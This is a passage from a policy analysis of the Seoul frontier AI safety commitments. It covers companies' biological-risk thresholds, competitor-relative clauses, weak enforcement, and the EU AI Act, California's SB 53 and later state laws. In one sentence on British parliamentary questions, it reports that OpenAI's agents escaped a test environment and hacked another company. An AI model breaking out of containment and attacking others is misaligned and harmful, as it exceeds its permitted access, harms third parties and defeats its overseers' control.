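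Google DeepMind's provision is looser, since the company may consider other public models when judging remaining risk. Anthropic's version 3.0 goes furthest in one respect, because the conduct of others affects whether Anthropic stops at all, as well as how strong its safeguards are.

An example illustrates the companies' case. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 in 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50. Anyone with bad intentions will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards will protect almost nobody while still hindering honest scientists.

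If OpenAI then lowers its own figure to 70, it is still more protective than the rival and can plausibly argue that the overall risk has hardly changed. The next company can compare itself with both and settle on 60. Each step is defensible by itself, but together they bring the whole industry close to the level of its least careful member. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns of this kind of collective weakening. Anterola and colleagues similarly argue that when one company's trigger is weaker or harder to verify, the others come under pressure to match it. OpenAI's conditions give the least protection when the rival's safeguards are worst, because that is when OpenAI's own relaxation adds least to the overall risk.

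No company appears to have used such a clause to relax its biological safeguards. Companies had an opportunity in June 2026, when Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with weak biological safeguards, though that model may not have been capable enough to count as high-risk. OpenAI still treated GPT-5.6 as High the following month and described its safeguards as its most robust yet, and Anthropic kept Fable 5's restrictions for Fable 5.1. So far, the companies' wish to avoid causing a disaster has mattered more than the clauses.

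If a company did invoke one, it would have to explain how that fits commitment IV. Its best argument would be that "risk" means the risk its own release adds, which is small when a more dangerous model is already available. But the Seoul text refers to "severe risks posed by a model or system", which most naturally means the danger of the model itself, whatever else is on the market.

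## What happens when a company breaks the promise

A company that breaks the Seoul commitments pays no fine, and no official body decides whether it has broken them, so the main sanction is bad publicity. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) have since made parts of the promise compulsory. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

### Whether any government checked

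The United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India have all hosted or co-hosted an AI summit since May 2024, but none appears to have published a list of the companies that kept the promise. As of June 2026, the UK and South Korean governments' official page for the commitments listed only one update since publication, which added the four late signatories.

In July 2025, a British MP asked how the government was making sure that signatories honoured their commitments. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, answered that it expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An MP also asked for an assessment of Google's compliance over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Clark's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), repeats the first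 answer and welcomes Google's latest framework, but contains no assessment. The Institute may have pressed companies hard in private, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or whether the companies listened.

The Paris summit was the obvious occasion for a check, since it was also the deadline. The AI Security Institute and the OECD brought experts together there, including people from Google DeepMind, Meta, and the nuclear and aviation industries. They discussed how to set thresholds but did not review which companies had set them.

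Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes a shift in focus from safety towards spreading the use of AI by the time of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* reports that companies made new voluntary promises there, the first of which was to produce evidence on how people use AI. The summit declaration created no mechanism for tracking voluntary commitments, according to CCG Delhi's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*. Such a mechanism was feasible, since the OECD runs a reporting framework for the G7's voluntary code for AI developers, and researchers have used it to evaluate the companies' answers.

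France convened a further meeting in November 2026. In the resulting declaration, reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories credit the Seoul commitments with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation. They promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse in hacking and CBRN weapons, and test results in a standard format, which would make companies much easier to compare. But the declaration does not record who kept the earlier promise, and two of the companies that signed it, Mistral AI and Cohere, had no published biological threshold at the last check.

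The governments have not followed through either. In Seoul, ministers agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules, the first being the lack of definitions for acceptable harms and risk thresholds. A government that has not decided how much risk is acceptable has little basis for telling a company that its threshold is too high.

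### What missing the deadline cost

The Midas Project gave the late and absent companies poor grades, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), repeated the overall count. Other consequences are hard to find. xAI had only a draft at the deadline, yet it joined a White House agreement on AI safety in September 2026. Mistral signed the Paris declaration alongside the British and French leaders.

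The best-known public accusation was against a company that had published its threshold on time. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. They objected to the delayed safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell under the Seoul commitment to report publicly on models' capabilities and limitations rather than the commitment to publish thresholds. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model, but nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

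Publicity therefore falls mainly on companies that people already watch. The press covers a late report from Google but mostly ignores a missing framework from Inflection AI. Public pressure can still influence a company that cares about its reputation. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research finding that developers often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

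Publicity works less well on things outsiders cannot see. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on their 2023 White House promises, the average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may have good security that they prefer not to describe. The Seoul commitments also cover the security of weights, and publicity cannot enforce a safeguard if nobody outside the company knows whether it exists.

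### What the new laws require

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. Developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and a company that refuses to sign it must still comply with the Act.

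SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

| Requirement | Seoul commitments | EU Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Not mentioned | CBRN is a specified risk | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons |
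| Threshold | Point at which risk is intolerable | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose catastrophic risk |
| Minimum harm | None stated | No casualty figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Publication | Full framework, with exceptions | Framework to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Framework on the company's website |
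| Stopping | No development or deployment if safeguards fail | Proceed only if risk is acceptable | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| Outside assessment | Explain outsiders' role, "if at all" | Required, with exceptions | Describe the use of third parties |
| Changes | Publish reasons | Explain to the AI Office | Publish the change and a justification within 30 days |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

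The European Code has the strictest requirements for the wording of thresholds. METR quotes its requirement that risk tiers be "measurable", which is similar to the Seoul note that someone should be able to assess a breach. The Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's leading models have already reached High, so OpenAI would rely on its Critical threshold to meet this requirement.

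California's SB 53 is clearer about the size of the harm, so a company could not count only disasters with thousands of victims. The law also deals with part of the baseline problem, because it excludes information only if people can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model behind today's chatbots. A company therefore cannot discount dangerous information just because a rival's chatbot also provides it.

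SB 53 requires less than the Seoul promise does on stopping development. A company must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model, and must then follow its own framework. The law doesn't require the company to stop development if the framework contains no promise to do so.

The fines also differ greatly. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue, while the European maximum is $600 million, or 3%. A Californian fine would therefore matter mostly as an official finding that the company broke its promise, which the Seoul process never provided. California could still impose several fines for several violations.

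New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits will check whether companies do what they have said in writing.

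The US federal government has chosen another voluntary agreement, the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan focused on internal controls and independent audits. Unlike the Seoul governments, the White House has kept setting deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. But an auditor can only check a company against some standard. If the company's biological threshold is "meaningful uplift", the auditor can confirm that staff held the required meetings but will struggle to judge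 whether their conclusion was correct.

The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) points out that federal review of models before release is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments, and argues that a rigorous and predictable process needs a statute.

Britain, which helped start the commitments, has no law on frontier AI safety. In May 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied by pointing to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots, neither of which sets a threshold for a model's capabilities (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked again in September, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The business committee's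 report two months later noted that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and that Britain lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

### Three signatories under the rules

These rules apply unevenly to OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. OpenAI's threshold is one of the stronger ones because it defines "novice" and uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Microsoft's threshold is vaguer, and Mistral has not published one.

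| Rule | OpenAI | Microsoft | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act and Code | Applies | Applies if it offers a systemic-risk model | Applies if it offers a systemic-risk model |
| California's SB 53 | Applies | Applies if it has trained a large enough model | Probably too small |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Will apply | Same condition as in California | Depends on its revenue and models |
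| White House agreement | Signed | Not among the six | Not among the six |

**OpenAI** would have to change least. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* already uses a limit of 50 deaths, and the main gap is that it puts no number on "meaningful counterfactual assistance". OpenAI could largely fix this by adding warning levels like those in GPT-6 Astra's system card, and some for chemistry, to its framework before testing a model, which would give a regulator something definite to check.

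SB 53 also makes some of OpenAI's voluntary promises legally binding. If a model reached the Critical threshold and OpenAI kept developing it without the safeguards promised in its published framework, California's attorney general could seek a fine. Under the Seoul commitments alone, OpenAI would face only criticism.

**Microsoft** would have more to do in Europe than in California. Its framework has several risk levels, so it could easily meet the requirement to have one that its models have not reached. But the levels METR quotes depend on "meaningful uplift" with no stated baseline. To make them measurable, Microsoft would need to name a test, a comparison group and a result that counts as crossing the threshold. If it kept its qualitative thresholds, the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept them.

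California would probably accept Microsoft's current wording, even if it is vague, because SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds but sets no minimum standard of precision. Microsoft is also not part of the White House agreement, so it has not promised the administration an outside auditor, though Illinois could require one from 2028.

Mistral is the most revealing case because European law could fully apply to it without making it publish a threshold. Under the Code, Mistral gives the AI Office its framework for any model with systemic risk. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Paris declaration commits Mistral to disclose its models' capabilities and known risks, but not to publish a threshold. The Seoul promise, which nobody enforces, is therefore still the only commitment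 that clearly requires Mistral to publish one.

Zhipu is even harder to hold accountable. European law applies if the company offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, even if it publishes the weights for free. But a fine after the release would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

### Copying the companies' frameworks into law

Voluntary frameworks gave legislators examples to compare and copy. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. By 2025, both the EU Code and SB 53 required a framework with thresholds, safeguards and named responsibilities. A company that had already published a framework could hardly argue that writing one was impossible.

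The strongest argument for having made an unenforceable promise may be that it let legislators learn from company practice before writing laws. In 2023, they would have had to invent thresholds for a technology that few of them understood. After two years of company practice, they could see which parts of the promise companies could manage and which parts companies left vague. The laws then added what the promise lacked, including fines and a public authority to receive the documents.

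Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry practice to keep this role. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports their argument that fast-changing practices developed under government oversight could address the risks without a "race to the bottom". They have a point about speed, because a statute that named a particular biology test could be out of date within a year.

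A law that makes companies follow their own thresholds puts those with precise thresholds at greater legal risk than those with vague ones. Suppose two companies each find that a new model raises novices' success on a laboratory task by 17 percentage points. The first company's framework promises extra safeguards at 15 points. The second promises "appropriate measures" in response to "meaningful uplift". Both release their models without adding safeguards. The first has broken its framework and could owe $1 million, while the second can say that it did not consider 17 points meaningful. The law therefore gives companies a reason to remove numbers from their frameworks.

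SaferAI notes that SB 53 fines companies for violating their own frameworks, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Looser wording in a framework makes a violation harder for regulators to prove.

There is little evidence so far that companies have responded this way. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop regardless of rivals in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, which fits the worry. But it gave competition as its reason, which would have applied without the law. OpenAI became stricter on harm, adopting a casualty figure far below the one in its older framework. However, both companies now have a separate document for legal compliance. If regulators treat only that document as binding, a company could keep its more ambitious promises in its other document and break them without legal penalty.

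The European approach guards better against vagueness because the AI Office can object to an unmeasurable tier before any company crosses it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does, since companies send it their frameworks in private. In California the documents are public, but the law sets no test of their quality. A law that combined the two approaches would require a company to publish the kind of person it has in mind, the baseline, the test and the result that counts as a breach, and would treat any threshold that lacks these details as missing.

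Even that would let the company choose its own risk threshold. The business committee argues that government, answerable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. A regulator could start with a modest rule, such as a maximum yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and let companies propose tests to show that they stay below it. The estimates would be poor at first, but a company that wanted to accept more risk would need the regulator's permission.
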